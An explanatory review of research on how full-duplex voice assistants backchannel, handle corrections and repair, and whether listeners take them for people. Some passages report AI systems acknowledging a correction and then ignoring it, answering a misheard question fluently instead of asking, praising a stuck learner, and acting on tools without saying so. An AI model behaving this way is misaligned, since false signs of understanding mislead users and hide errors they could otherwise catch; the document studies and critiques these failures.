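A model trained on recorded conversations learns which moments tend to be followed by an "mhm". It can use anything that helps it predict them, including a drop in pitch, a pause, a "you know?" or the meaning of the story. Ward and Tsukahara's rule shows that the model can predict some of these moments from pitch alone. Some training methods do little to make it learn more than that. Kyutai's backchannel reward, for example, counts a short sound as correct if it comes at nearly the same time as a human listener's, whether or not it suits what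 the speaker has just said.

None of this proves that a model ignores the user's words. In Moshi, the network that condenses the conversation supplies both the "mhm" and the answer, so the "mhm" may well depend on what the user said. In GPT-Live, the "mhmm" is less closely connected to the answer, because the model that produces it may hand the question to another model to answer.

### Checking models against human listeners

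In *Talking Turns*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined whether models backchannel and interrupt when people would. Having people judge every moment of a conversation would have cost too much, so they trained a model to make these judgments.

This judge was trained on 2,000 conversations from Switchboard, the collection of American phone calls. It uses the previous 30 seconds of audio to estimate how likely each of five events is in the next 40 milliseconds: the speaker continues, the listener backchannels, the turn changes, both people compete for the floor, or nobody speaks. Given one moment when a real listener backchannelled and another when nobody did, it rated a backchannel as more likely at the first moment about 89% of the time on new Switchboard calls and 83% on the Fisher calls. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

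Eleven people, mostly the researchers and their colleagues, then spent about four hours in total talking to Moshi and another four talking to a cascaded system built from small open models. The table shows how often each kind of event happened, as a share of the 40-millisecond steps in which it could have happened.

| Listener | Began a backchannel | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| People in Switchboard | 0.30% | 0.4% |
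| People in other recordings | 0.09% | 0.4% |
| Moshi | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Cascaded system | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Listeners in Switchboard produce roughly one backchannel for every 13 seconds of the other person's speech, compared with about one every seven minutes for the two systems.

Kyutai measured a very different rate for the same Moshi, 4.4 backchannels a minute, but it used recorded clips and counted any single word lasting under a second, while Arora and colleagues counted only common listener phrases in live conversation. The judge also found few moments in the conversations with Moshi when a backchannel would have been appropriate, so people may give a machine fewer openings for one than they give each other.

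Moshi interrupted about as often as people do, but at different moments. The judge usually predicted people's interruptions, but when Moshi interrupted, the judge had often predicted that the user would keep speaking. Arora and colleagues conclude that Moshi interrupts too aggressively. Moshi also tended to keep talking when users interrupted it, and they took the floor only 17% of the time, compared with more than 60% between people. The cascaded system rarely interrupted, and when it did, the cause was mostly mistakes in detecting speech.

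Arora and colleagues suggest reducing Moshi's interruptions by making the end-of-padding token less likely while the user is talking. That would probably make its backchannels even rarer, because an "mhm" begins with the same token as an interruption.

The judge is useful but limited. It agreed with what people had done more than 60% of the time on most measures, but less than 80% of the time on many of them. It also scores every system against the standard of American phone calls, so it would penalise a booking system that sensibly kept quiet.

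### Asking a model to listen differently

In *INSTRUCT-FD*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change how they listen when told to. They wrote conversations in 29 kinds of situation, turned them into synthetic speech and played them to six systems, 912 test cases in all. They often reused a conversation with a different instruction, such as to backchannel at a certain cue or to listen in silence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a timed transcript of each test, and its verdicts matched human verdicts in 89% of a sample of 180.

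The table shows how often each system did as instructed. The changes are in percentage points, relative to the same conversations without the instruction.

| System | Backchannelled when told to | Change | Stayed silent when told to | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live | 50.0% | +42.5 | 72.4% | +3.5 |
| MiniCPM-o | 12.5% | +6.7 | 59.6% | +10.6 |
| PersonaPlex | 5.8% | −2.5 | 66.7% | +5.8 |
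| Moshi | 1.7% | −6.7 | 12.8% | +1.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | 0.0% | 0.0 | 7.1% | −1.0 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0.0% | 0.0 | 90.7% | −2.2 |

Only Gemini clearly responded to the instruction to backchannel. Fun-Audio-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, was just as quiet without an instruction to be silent as with one, so its silence is not evidence that it followed the instruction. A common failure was to produce a suitable acknowledgement after the user had finished, when it no longer counted as a backchannel. Systems did even worse when told to interrupt, with success rates between 2% and 12%.

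How often Gemini backchannelled depended heavily on the cue. It did so every time the user checked for attention with a phrase such as "you know?", and 92% of the time when the user announced a pause. The rate fell to 42% when the user said "um" while thinking, 17% when the user paused while telling an emotional story, and zero at the ends of clauses in a flowing explanation. English-speaking listeners put many of their "mhm"s at the ends of clauses, and work by Bavelas and her colleagues suggests that a response matters most during an emotional story.

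When instructed to stay silent, Gemini did so in only 8% of the cases with an announced pause. This kind of pause may prompt it to speak regardless of the instruction, so the instruction to backchannel may mainly shorten what it says.

Eleven people took a version of the same test, choosing about every two seconds what the model should do. They were right in 90% of cases overall but only 64% of the backchannel cases. Gemini's 50% therefore looks better when compared with the human score, and some of the test's "correct" moments were probably debatable. Tang and colleagues did not test GPT-Live.

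### An English model listening to French

*From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (Soltani and Boulianne, 2026) rebuilds Full-Duplex-Bench with real French recordings and uses it to test systems that weren't built for French. It also scores the people in the recordings, to compare with the systems' scores. The backchannel test uses phone calls from 1996 between Canadian French speakers, mostly friends and relatives.

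| Listener | Speech heard | Backchannels per minute | Distance from reference timing (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | French | 6.8 | 0.59 |
| PersonaPlex | French | 6.6 | 0.82 |
| PersonaPlex | English | 5.8 | 0.76 |
| Cascaded system for French | French | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Cascaded system for English | French | 0.4 | 0.97 |

PersonaPlex, an English model, backchannelled to French speakers about as often as French speakers do. But when a French speaker interrupted it, its answers scored 0.15 out of 5 for content, compared with 4.70 in English. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, which penalises replies in the wrong language, but the comparison still suggests that a model can say "mhm" as often as a human without following the conversation. PersonaPlex's timing was much worse than human timing in both languages.

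The French cascaded system did much worse than PersonaPlex despite being built for French, so a system's design seems to matter more here than its language. But the French system took about eight seconds to answer a finished turn and about five to answer an interruption, so a fast French speech model would make a fairer comparison. The French backchannel test also has only 37 clips, and exact rates depend on the set-up. Kyutai recorded less than half as many backchannels from PersonaPlex in English.

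Soltani and Boulianne also used recordings of hotel bookings in which a human operator secretly posed as an automated system. They had to leave backchannels out of that test because the operators produced too few. The operators may have been imitating a machine, or a caller booking a room may not talk for long enough to need an "mhm". In either case, a high rate of backchannels isn't the right target for every conversation.

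Other measures of timing were broadly similar across the two languages. People also responded too slowly after an interruption to score well on the benchmark. They took 1.6 to 2.2 seconds, while PersonaPlex took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on the same recordings.

### How users received GPT-Live's noises

The research models mostly backchannel too little, but the early complaints about GPT-Live were that it did so too much. A day after the launch, 钛媒体's *OpenAI的新语音模型，先把用户烦到了* (roughly, "OpenAI's new voice model has annoyed users first") described online opinion as polarised, with some people seeing great potential in the voice and many others finding its constant responses tiresome.

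For TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice*, Becca Caddy tried several of the voices for about 20 minutes and counted more than 100 "hmmm"s, "yeeeah"s and similar noises, including 20 "hmmm"s in five minutes from the voice named Maple. Five noises a minute would not be many for a human listener, at least by the French figures, but Caddy's count also includes hesitations during the voice's own turns, which aren't backchannels. The drawn-out sounds and the pauses after them seem to have annoyed Caddy as much as the number of noises. Caddy still ended up talking more openly, without ever believing there was a person on the other end.

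During the preview, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that the model interrupted to laugh at remarks that weren't jokes, which felt "rude and condescending". He called this an obscure bug and reported it to OpenAI. Specific responses such as laughter are riskier than generic ones because they have to fit what the person has just said.

Other users liked the result. In *How to use ChatGPT's new, more natural Voice Mode for conversations*, Ahmed (2026) describes soon no longer thinking about the other party being an AI. McNeal (2026) writes in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that, according to OpenAI, use of voice has nearly doubled since GPT-Live's release. That is hard to reconcile with widespread irritation, but it doesn't show that people like the "mhmm"s, because GPT-Live also brought better answers and people may put up with the noises to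 get them.

People who dislike these acknowledgements have few ways to avoid them. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists no setting for them. Users can ask the voice to change its style or to wait until they want a response, but according to the page, a long pause or background speech may still trigger one. OpenAI plans to retire the older voice modes on 11 December 2026, except for video and screen sharing.

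### Whether a machine's "mhm" is honest

In its launch announcement, OpenAI says the voice produces "mhmm" and "got it" "so you know it's following along". Whether that claim is fair depends on what an "mhm" conveys. In 1992, the linguist Jens Allwood and colleagues distinguished several things that listener feedback can show: that the listener is still in contact, has perceived the words, has understood them, or has some reaction to them.

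A machine's "mhm" is a useful sign of contact, because a caller who has been talking for 20 seconds and heard nothing may wonder whether the line has dropped. The sign is also accurate, since a full-duplex model is processing the caller's speech at that moment. It is no worse than many human ones, because people often murmur "mhm" while thinking about something else.

Caddy takes the opposite view in TechRadar, arguing that ChatGPT has no need to make noises to show that it is listening, and that they make a tool feel like a companion. On this view, an "mhm" is an empty display. Ward's program supports this view, because it followed speakers' pitch rather than their meaning and they noticed nothing wrong. PersonaPlex's frequent backchannels to French also support it. An "mhm" can still be a true sign of contact, but these findings show that a speaker can't infer understanding from it, however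 well timed it is. Whether users infer understanding anyway, and see the voice differently as a result, is a separate empirical question.

Measurement could settle part of the dispute. Suppose callers read out 100 groups of digits and a system mishears ten of them. If it says "mhm" after every group, a caller who hears one can be 90% sure that the system got the digits right, which is no surer than before hearing it. If the system holds back the "mhm" after five of the ten misheard groups, 90 of the remaining 95 are correct, and the caller can be about 95% sure. The "mhm" then carries some information about what the system heard, and its absence carries much more. Talking Turns, Instruct-FD and the French benchmark all measure when a backchannel comes, but none of them measures how reliably it indicates that the system heard correctly.

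The wording of an acknowledgement matters too. "Mhm" can pass as a sign of contact, but "got it" tells the user that the system has understood, which is false if it has misheard. OpenAI already ties some of the voice's short phrases to what the system is doing. According to its release notes, in October it gave the voice a wider range of phrases to tell users when it is searching. Users can check those phrases against the result. Acknowledgements could work in a similar way if the system answered a clear "fifteen" with "mhm" and an unclear one with "Sorry, fifteen or fifty?"

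## Repair: fixing misunderstandings in real time

Repair is the set of practices speakers use to fix trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, such as asking "Sorry, fifteen or fifty?" A failed repair can lead a caller to take the wrong train, whereas a badly timed "mhm" is only irritating.

The standard account of repair is *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977). They chose the term "repair" over "correction" because people often fix things that weren't wrong. One speaker in their recordings says "the bell r-" and starts again with "the doorbell rang", although "the bell rang" would have been fine. Speakers also make audible mistakes that nobody fixes.

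The person who starts a repair may not be the one who completes it. This gives four combinations, shown here with examples from the 1977 recordings in simplified spelling.

| Who starts it | Who completes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | "the bell r- the doorbell rang" |
| Listener | Speaker | Told that Al is here, Roger asks "He is?" and Dan replies "Well, he was." |
| Speaker | Listener | "I can't think of his first name", says one person, and the other supplies "Dan Watts". |
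| Listener | Listener | One person says "playing around" and the other changes it to "fooling around". |

Speakers repair their own talk far more often than listeners repair it for them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, where "preference" refers to how conversation is organised rather than to what anyone wants. The speaker gets the first chances to fix a problem, during the turn and just after it, and usually succeeds before the turn is over. A listener who notices a problem generally asks about it and lets the speaker fix it, which takes at least one more turn. A voice system takes away the user's chance to self-correct if it silently replaces their words with a guess at what they meant.

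Some misunderstandings become apparent only when the listener replies. In one recording, Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open, and Zebrach starts pointing some out. Annie then says, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." Analysts call this third-position repair. It works because the reply shows how the listener understood the question. In the subtitle of his article *Repair after Next Turn*, Schegloff calls such repair the "last structurally provided defense" of mutual understanding. If Annie had not corrected Zebrach then, the two might have gone on talking about different things.

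The rail caller's "Sorry, Saturday" comes at the same point in the conversation, but it fixes the caller's own mistake, since the system had understood "Sunday".

### Asking the narrowest possible question

*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) studied repairs started by listeners in 12 languages from eight families, including Argentine Sign Language. It found 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours of informal conversation between friends and relatives, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Three formats accounted for 92% of them on average.

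| Format | Example | What the speaker usually does next |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Repeats the whole turn |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | Supplies or clarifies one part |
| Restricted offer | "You mean Tuesday?" | Confirms it or puts it right |

The open request sounds similar around the world. *Is “Huh?” a Universal Word?* lists a word of roughly the same form in 31 languages.

People tended to ask for clarification in the most specific way they could. When there was no obvious source of trouble, they used an open request, such as "Huh?", 39% of the time. That rose to 78% when there was noise during the problem turn and to 76% when the listener was busy with something else, because someone who has caught nothing can't ask about a particular word. If a first attempt failed, the next was an open request less than 20% of the time.

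A specific question takes more effort from the listener but saves the speaker from repeating everything. The question and its answer together were about as long as the one turn they repaired. Listeners could have left more of the work to the speaker by always saying "huh?", but they didn't do so in any of the 12 languages.

To take part in repair, a voice model has to cope with "uh" and restarts, and replace a detail even if it has already acted on it. It also has to detect when it has probably misheard and ask a narrow question instead of guessing.

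The decision to ask can be written as a comparison of costs. If p is the probability that the system heard correctly, it should ask when

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

Suppose asking "Fifteen or fifty?" and hearing the answer takes three seconds. If a wrong platform number would take 15 seconds to sort out, the system should ask only when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. If a wrong ticket would waste an hour of the caller's time, it should ask when the chance is above about 0.1%, which means nearly always. This rule is useful only if the system can estimate its own chance of error reasonably well.

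### Hesitations and restarts

Suppose someone phoning a rail service says "Leeds on, uh, Sun- Saturday". The "uh" and the broken-off word show that "Saturday" replaces "Sunday". Software that removes them may pass on "Leeds on Sunday Saturday", which is harder to interpret. But a system can't treat every "uh" as the start of a correction, since people also say it while searching for a word.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six voice systems on this kind of speech in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*. Twelve people, some of them non-native English speakers, recorded 100 requests on everyday microphones. The systems had to fulfil the requests by calling simulated software tools, for example to search for flights or change a payment method. A request counted as completed only if the system called exactly the right tools and got every detail right. The last column in the table shows how often a system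 called a tool before the user had finished speaking.

| System | All requests | With "um" or "uh" | With pauses | With self-corrections | Called a tool early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 62% | 56% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 59% | 50% | 35% | 17% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 62% | 44% | 47% | 18% |
| Cascaded system | 45% | 45% | 44% | 18% | not reported |
| Grok | 43% | 48% | 33% | 29% | 42% |
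| Ultravox | 41% | 41% | 33% | 35% | 23% |

Fillers such as "um" did no visible harm. Lin and colleagues conclude that self-corrections remain difficult for every system, but their results support this more strongly for some systems than for others. The cascaded system, Gemini Live 3.1 and Grok did much worse on self-corrections than on requests overall. GPT-Realtime did almost equally well on both, so its failures may have more to do with the tasks than with the corrections. The groups of recordings are also small (roughly 10 to 30 each, judging by the scores) and contain different tasks. A fairer test would compare each request with a fluent version of the same request.

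A system that starts a task before the user finishes speaking can miss a correction. In one recording, a user asks for a flight to Rome on 1 June, then changes the city to Milan and the date to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 started searching for flights to Rome 2.27 seconds before the user finished and never corrected the destination. The cascaded system also searched for Rome. Lin and colleagues think its speech recogniser had finalised its transcript before the correction arrived. Only GPT-Realtime, which waited until 2.55 seconds after the user finished, got full marks.

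A system may as well start a flight search while the user is talking, since it can easily repeat the search if the user changes the city. But it should wait to buy the ticket until the user has had a chance to object. The harm in the Rome case came from keeping the old result after the user had changed the request, not from starting early.

A short holding phrase can provide some of that time. In the design tested in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026), one model listens and speaks while another calls the tools. The speaking model says something like "Let me pull that up" before the other model calls a tool. It keeps listening, so the tool call usually reflects the complete request. With a large open model making the tool calls, this system roughly matched the smaller GPT-realtime-mini on the same benchmark. The full GPT-realtime did best on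 almost every measure among the duplex speech models compared.

### Corrections in a longer conversation

A self-correction within one request is over in seconds, but in a longer conversation the system also has to remember the new version. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having OpenAI's gpt-realtime play the user. In the correction tasks, the simulated user might order a cold coffee and later ask for a hot one instead. In the entity-tracking tasks, it referred to the same thing in different ways, such as "the quieter one" and then "the one near the park". It either waited for its turn (slow) or pushed the conversation along and sometimes interrupted (fast). A Gemini model scored the results from 1 to 5.

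| System | Correction, fast | Correction, slow | Entity tracking, fast | Entity tracking, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 4.02 | 3.94 | 4.51 | 4.12 |
| Moshi | 2.88 | 3.46 | 2.76 | 3.84 |
| Freeze-Omni | 2.74 | 3.50 | 2.62 | 2.86 |

Moshi and Freeze-Omni handled corrections much better when the user slowed down and left clear boundaries between turns. A weak system can therefore work better if users give up the quick, overlapping conversation that full-duplex models are supposed to allow. GPT-Realtime scored slightly lower on both measures at the slower pace, although it followed instructions better in the entity-tracking tasks. Its lead over the other two may be partly unfair because the simulated user was the same kind of model. All three systems followed instructions less well as the conversation went on.

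These scores are less precise than their decimal places imply. In a sample of 120 conversations covering every kind of task, the correlation between the Gemini judge's correction scores and those of human raters was 0.59. Ray and colleagues object that the tasks are scripted scenarios in which the system never has to change a real database. An assistant can tell a customer it has changed an order from cold coffee to hot and still send the cold order to the kitchen.

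### When the correction interrupts the answer

A repair requires the system to stop for the interruption and then work out what has changed and what still holds. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 200 conversations. It simulated a user who interrupted at a fixed delay after the assistant began to answer, usually to add or change a requirement. Human reviewers then wrote a checklist for each conversation, and a reply that missed any item failed.

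The table gives the number of failures of each kind, with invented examples from the rail call.

| Failure | Example | Grok | GPT-realtime | Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | Gemini Live 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't apply the change | Says "Saturday, of course", then gives the Sunday time | 42 | 29 | 73 | 38 |
| Forgets an earlier requirement | Switches to Saturday but forgets that the caller wanted a direct train | 39 | 45 | 53 | 65 |
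| Drops the original request | Asked whether the train also has a café, answers that and never gives the time | 16 | 35 | 16 | 64 |
| Other | | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| **Conversations passed** | | 48.5% | 45.0% | 26.5% | 16.5% |

A user could easily miss the first kind of failure, because the system acknowledges the correction and sounds as though it has understood. A test that measured only how quickly the system stopped talking would not detect it either.

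Modi and colleagues built the benchmark from conversations in which an automated check had already flagged at least one model's reply as a failure, so it consists of hard cases, and these figures don't show that voice systems mishandle most corrections. They also reran 48 of the conversations without the interruption, giving the models the same information after they had finished speaking. Failures fell from 92 to 55, which suggests that being interrupted makes the task harder. But well over half of the failures remained, so much of the difficulty lay in combining the requirements, even without an interruption. Some of the drop may also come from choosing conversations that had gone badly, because a model that failed once by chance may well pass on a second attempt.

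None of the three benchmarks included GPT-Live, which came out later.

### Mishearing without asking

All three benchmarks mainly test how a system handles a user's corrections, and much less whether it starts a repair itself. The third version of Full-Duplex-Bench even discourages systems from starting one, because each recording ends with 30 seconds of background sound. A system that asked "Rome or Milan?" would get no answer and would probably fail the task.

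*Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT* (Waring, 2026) uses conversation analysis to study this side of repair, comparing 30 recordings of English learners talking to ChatGPT with 30 of learners talking to proficient human speakers. Every conversation started from the same instruction to chat like classmates after a weekend.

ChatGPT rarely started a repair. When one learner said they had seen the opera *Moby Dick*, ChatGPT was silent for three seconds and then called *La Bohème* "such a classic". Waring argues that the two names sound too different for this to be a mishearing. That is a good argument for a human listener, but a speech model can turn unclear audio into a likely answer that sounds nothing like the original. In either case, ChatGPT could have solved the problem by asking "Which opera?"

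ChatGPT's help was also unreliable. One learner asked what "genre" meant and how to spell it, and ChatGPT defined and spelled "thriller" instead. Another got stuck mid-sentence for three seconds, and ChatGPT replied that it sounded great. When a learner talking with a human partner also got stuck, while describing leftover goods in a shop, the partner offered the missing words, "it's not new".

Waring describes this pattern as putting progress ahead of mutual understanding. The instruction to "keep the conversation going" may have encouraged ChatGPT to do this, but the human partners received it too and still stopped to check. Waring presents selected extracts and doesn't count how often each kind of repair occurred. All the ChatGPT recordings predate GPT-Live's release.

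ChatGPT's turns also differed from human ones in timing and content. In one extract, a learner described a relaxing weekend and waited 1.8 seconds for a response. Between people, such a delay often signals an unwelcome reply, but ChatGPT answered that the weekend sounded cosy. Its turns were usually long, and many followed the same sequence of praise, a reason for the praise and a new question.

Learners did benefit from being able to speak at length, choose the topic and practise phrases such as "Sorry, could you speak more slowly?", which ordinary language classes leave little room for. They got plenty of practice at asking for repairs but very little at answering such requests, which they would also need to do in conversations with people.

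### Talking around the machine

In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) examined what people do to prevent trouble. They recorded visitors talking to Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a French museum in 2022, and people using ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode at home in 2025. Both systems used silence to decide when to speak. Both also tended to treat any speech they detected as a turn that needed a response, which Rudaz and colleagues call the "omnirelevance" of speech.

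Emma, one of the people at home, has a visual impairment and was using a voice assistant for the first time. She asked ChatGPT to read a newspaper aloud. Whenever it agreed to continue, she said something like "oui" or "d'accord", as she might have with a human reader. Each time, ChatGPT began the next sentence, broke off, and started again, except after one "oui" that didn't interrupt it because she whispered. After the fifth interruption she twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, which Rudaz and colleagues interpret as a reaction to her own slip. She made no more of these responses in the remaining several minutes, and ChatGPT stopped breaking off.

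In another recording, ChatGPT was teaching a card game to Cédric, a beginner playing with two people who knew the game better. ChatGPT said that each player should get ten cards. Guillaume, one of the more experienced players, held up three fingers and mouthed "trois". Cédric then told ChatGPT that they would play with three, and it replied that three was perfect to start with. The players had repaired the mistake among themselves, using gestures and whispers so that the phone wouldn't pick up the correction.

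The study analyses three recordings in detail, and one of its authors was a player in the card game, so it can't show how common this behaviour is. But it does show what the work consists of. Emma had to give up a habit that helps human conversations flow, and the card players had to control the volume of everything they said.

Full-duplex models could spare users some of this work. A model that recognises "oui" as a backchannel can keep reading. But GPT-Live sometimes answered background voices in Agora's test, so the card players might still have had to whisper.

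### Who does the work of repair

Users of older systems already did much of the repair, so the burden has not simply moved from the machine to the user. Visitors to the museum leaned towards Pepper, spoke slowly and loudly, and waited for it to be ready. Rudaz and colleagues found that people worked around ChatGPT in different ways, partly because its microphone picked up much more.

The burden of noticing misunderstandings, though, does seem to have shifted towards the user. When Pepper failed to recognise something, it asked "Comment?" ("What?") and displayed a question mark on its screen. When it did recognise something, the screen showed the words, so visitors could see what it had heard. Pepper asked at the wrong moments and often seemed foolish, but it made its failures obvious. ChatGPT's reply about *La Bohème* was fluent, and the learner had to notice the mistake and decide whether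 to object. A better language model can make such mistakes harder to notice by producing a plausible answer to almost any misheard question.

When people talk, the listener's next turn gives the speaker a chance to catch a misunderstanding. A voice system can do the same by including the important details in its answer. If it says "The last train to Leeds on Saturday is at ten fifteen", the caller can check the day and the destination without an extra question. "It's at ten fifteen" is quicker, but the caller can't tell which day the system looked up.

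Users can't correct a mistake that the system never reveals. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 requests in the third version of Full-Duplex-Bench, but it still called a tool in 86% of those cases. A user who hears nothing will probably assume that the system didn't hear the request and repeat it, which could lead the system to perform the same action twice, such as buying a second ticket.

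## Whether people take the voice for a person

People may mistake a spoken AI for a person, be polite to it or become attached to it, and any of these reactions can happen without the others. One caller may believe that a railway clerk answered when it was a machine. Another may know that the voice is software and still apologise for keeping it waiting. A third may ring most evenings for a chat and feel low when the line is down. Ahmed knew all along that GPT-Live was an AI but soon stopped thinking about that fact, and people grow attached to chatbots that openly say they are AI.

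Timing may affect some reactions to a voice more than others. For example, a reply after 200 milliseconds could make the voice seem attentive without convincing anyone that a human is speaking.

### A Turing test for speech

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people who exchanged written messages with it could tell it from a human. Language models now pass this test in writing. *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (Bradley, 2026) reports that judges choosing between GPT-4.5 and a real person took the model for the human 73% of the time. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the judges therefore chose the real person only 27% of the time. The models did better when instructed to behave like ordinary people rather than polished assistants.

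In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the first Turing test for systems that both listen and answer in speech. In a recording studio, 28 volunteers talked to nine systems for 20 to 60 seconds at a time, using the same opening lines with each. Many of the systems had instructions to play a role, such as a taxi driver or the volunteer's mother, and not to mention that they were machines. Li and colleagues discarded the recordings in which a system revealed that it was one.

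They then put the recordings into an online game in which players listened to a conversation and decided whether the second speaker was human. By mid-September 2025, 397 people had made 2,968 judgements. The table shows how often players judged the second speaker human for eight of the nine systems and for two speech synthesis programs, which read out scripts of everyday conversations.

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
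|---|---|---|
| People | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Nari Dia (reading a script) | 37.8% | not tested |
| Spark-TTS (reading a script) | 25.6% | 36.6% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 30.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.9% | not tested |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 | 6.7% | 16.4% |
| iFLYTEK Spark | not tested | 14.0% |

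No system came near the human scores, or the 50% that Li and colleagues set as the pass mark. That mark is less meaningful here than in the written test, because these listeners judged one recording at a time and could call every speaker a machine. About two thirds of the test recordings contained an artificial voice, so listeners had reason to be suspicious, and they took 30% of the real Chinese speakers for machines. The gap between people and systems is far too large for suspicion to explain, but the order of the systems is less certain. The plan called for only nine test conversations per system in each language, and Kimi came first in English but near the bottom in Chinese.

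The players who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least. As more people get used to talking to machines, systems may have to improve just to keep fooling the same share of listeners.

Li and colleagues had 36 postgraduate students rate the recordings on 18 features, from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like), to find out what made the systems recognizable as machines. The systems did almost as well as people at remembering what had been said and at making sense. They did worse in how they spoke, with regular rhythm, flat intonation, stress on the wrong words, few "um"s and no audible breathing. Their voices also expressed little emotion, and their manner was too formal and too eager to please. When told that someone was going to Korea for five days, a system might reply, "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

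This diagnosis is less secure than the main result. Three experts who, unlike the players in the game, had been told which recordings were of machines reviewed the ratings and changed 29% of them, typically by about two points. They may have corrected careless ratings, but knowing which recordings were of machines may also have biased their changes.

### A test with the timing taken out

Li and colleagues adjusted the silences between speakers so that network delays and unusually long or short pauses wouldn't influence the listeners. They also removed many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, because the systems couldn't yet interrupt in the same way. Since the listeners only heard recordings, they couldn't interrupt to see how a speaker would react.

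Listeners recognised the systems most of the time, even though the silences had been adjusted and there were no interruptions. Both changes should have made the task harder, because the original silences would often have given away a machine and interruptions would have identified people. The sound of the voice and the manner of speaking were evidently enough to identify the systems, so better timing alone would probably not have let them pass as human.

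The results for the two speech synthesis programs support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues put 180 to 230 milliseconds between the programs' turns, close to the human average, and based some of the scripts on real conversations, but listeners took the programs for people no more than 38% of the time. The programs still did better than most of the interactive systems, which suggests that the interactive systems' wording and manner, as well as their voices, made them seem less human.

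The test can't show how much timing would matter for a voice that was convincing in every other way. It is also a poor guide to current systems, because the GPT-4o voice belongs to the generation that GPT-Live replaced and the other eight systems are about as old.

### Preferring a voice to another voice

OpenAI's launch tests are more recent and used live conversation, but they measured which system people preferred to talk to, not whether people took it for a person. The 75.7% preference for GPT-Live-1 over the older Advanced Voice Mode is therefore a different kind of result from GPT-4.5's similar score of 73% in the written Turing test, which is how often judges picked it as the human over a real person.

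According to OpenAI, the raters compared turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow, how natural the conversation felt, and their overall preference. That makes these tests more relevant to timing than the recordings in Li and colleagues' game. But the launch announcement doesn't give separate results for these qualities, and such ratings wouldn't show whether people believed a person was speaking. A user could find GPT-Live's pauses far more natural than the old voice's while still being sure that both are software.

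### More typical than a person

Comparing the machines' answers with real human ones should show more directly what the machines still lack. Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *SPEARBench* from 5,419 moments in the Seamless Interaction recordings when one person asked another a question. They played the conversation up to the end of the question to seven models, then used software to compare each model's answer with the real person's.

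The table shows four of the models. "Overlap" is the share of answers that began before the question had ended, and the delay covers only the other answers. The turn-taking score comes from a program trained on human conversations, and is higher when the program can more easily predict the pattern of speech and silence. "Matched energy" shows how closely the emotional intensity of the answer followed that of the question, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

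| Speaker | Sound quality (1 to 5) | Delay | Overlap | Turn-taking score | Matched energy | Pitch variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.22 | 0.74 s | 33.8% | 4.99 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 4.11 | 1.15 s | 0% | 5.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.72 | 2.14 s | 0% | 5.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| GPT-realtime-2 | 4.27 | 2.18 s | 23.6% | 5.33 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.34 | 2.72 s | 0% | 5.34 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

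All four models scored higher than people on sound quality and turn-taking. Their quality scores were higher because the program that rates quality favors clean, clear speech, and people mumble. The turn-taking result is more surprising, since these models took up to 2.7 seconds to reply. The score does detect bad timing, since Mini-Omni, a small model that overlapped 58% of the questions, got only 3.10. But human timing is varied, and a program that favors predictable patterns will give some of that variety lower scores, so a model that scores above people has more typical timing than they do, which doesn't make its timing more human.

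Thebaud and colleagues also count overlap as a fault, so the best possible result is 0%. Yet the people in the recordings overlapped a third of the questions, and presumably nobody usually minded. Never overlapping is polite, but a listener with enough time might find it unnatural.

People did better than the models at matching the other speaker's energy and varying their pitch. When someone asked a question excitedly, the human answer tended to be excited too, while the models' answers hardly changed. This fits the weaknesses Li and colleagues found in older systems. But Thebaud and colleagues used no human judges, so their results don't show which differences a listener would notice.

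### Which differences listeners notice

*Distributional Metrics for Evaluating Spoken Conversational Systems* (Bokkahalli Satish, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares measurements like these with listeners' votes. The study used recordings of 56 callers who had talked for roughly 2 to 13 minutes with voice systems from Google, OpenAI, Inworld and xAI, or with another person. Their tasks included booking a flight and arguing about cats and dogs. Other people listened to pairs of the AI conversations and cast a total of 1,026 votes for the one in each pair that seemed more human.

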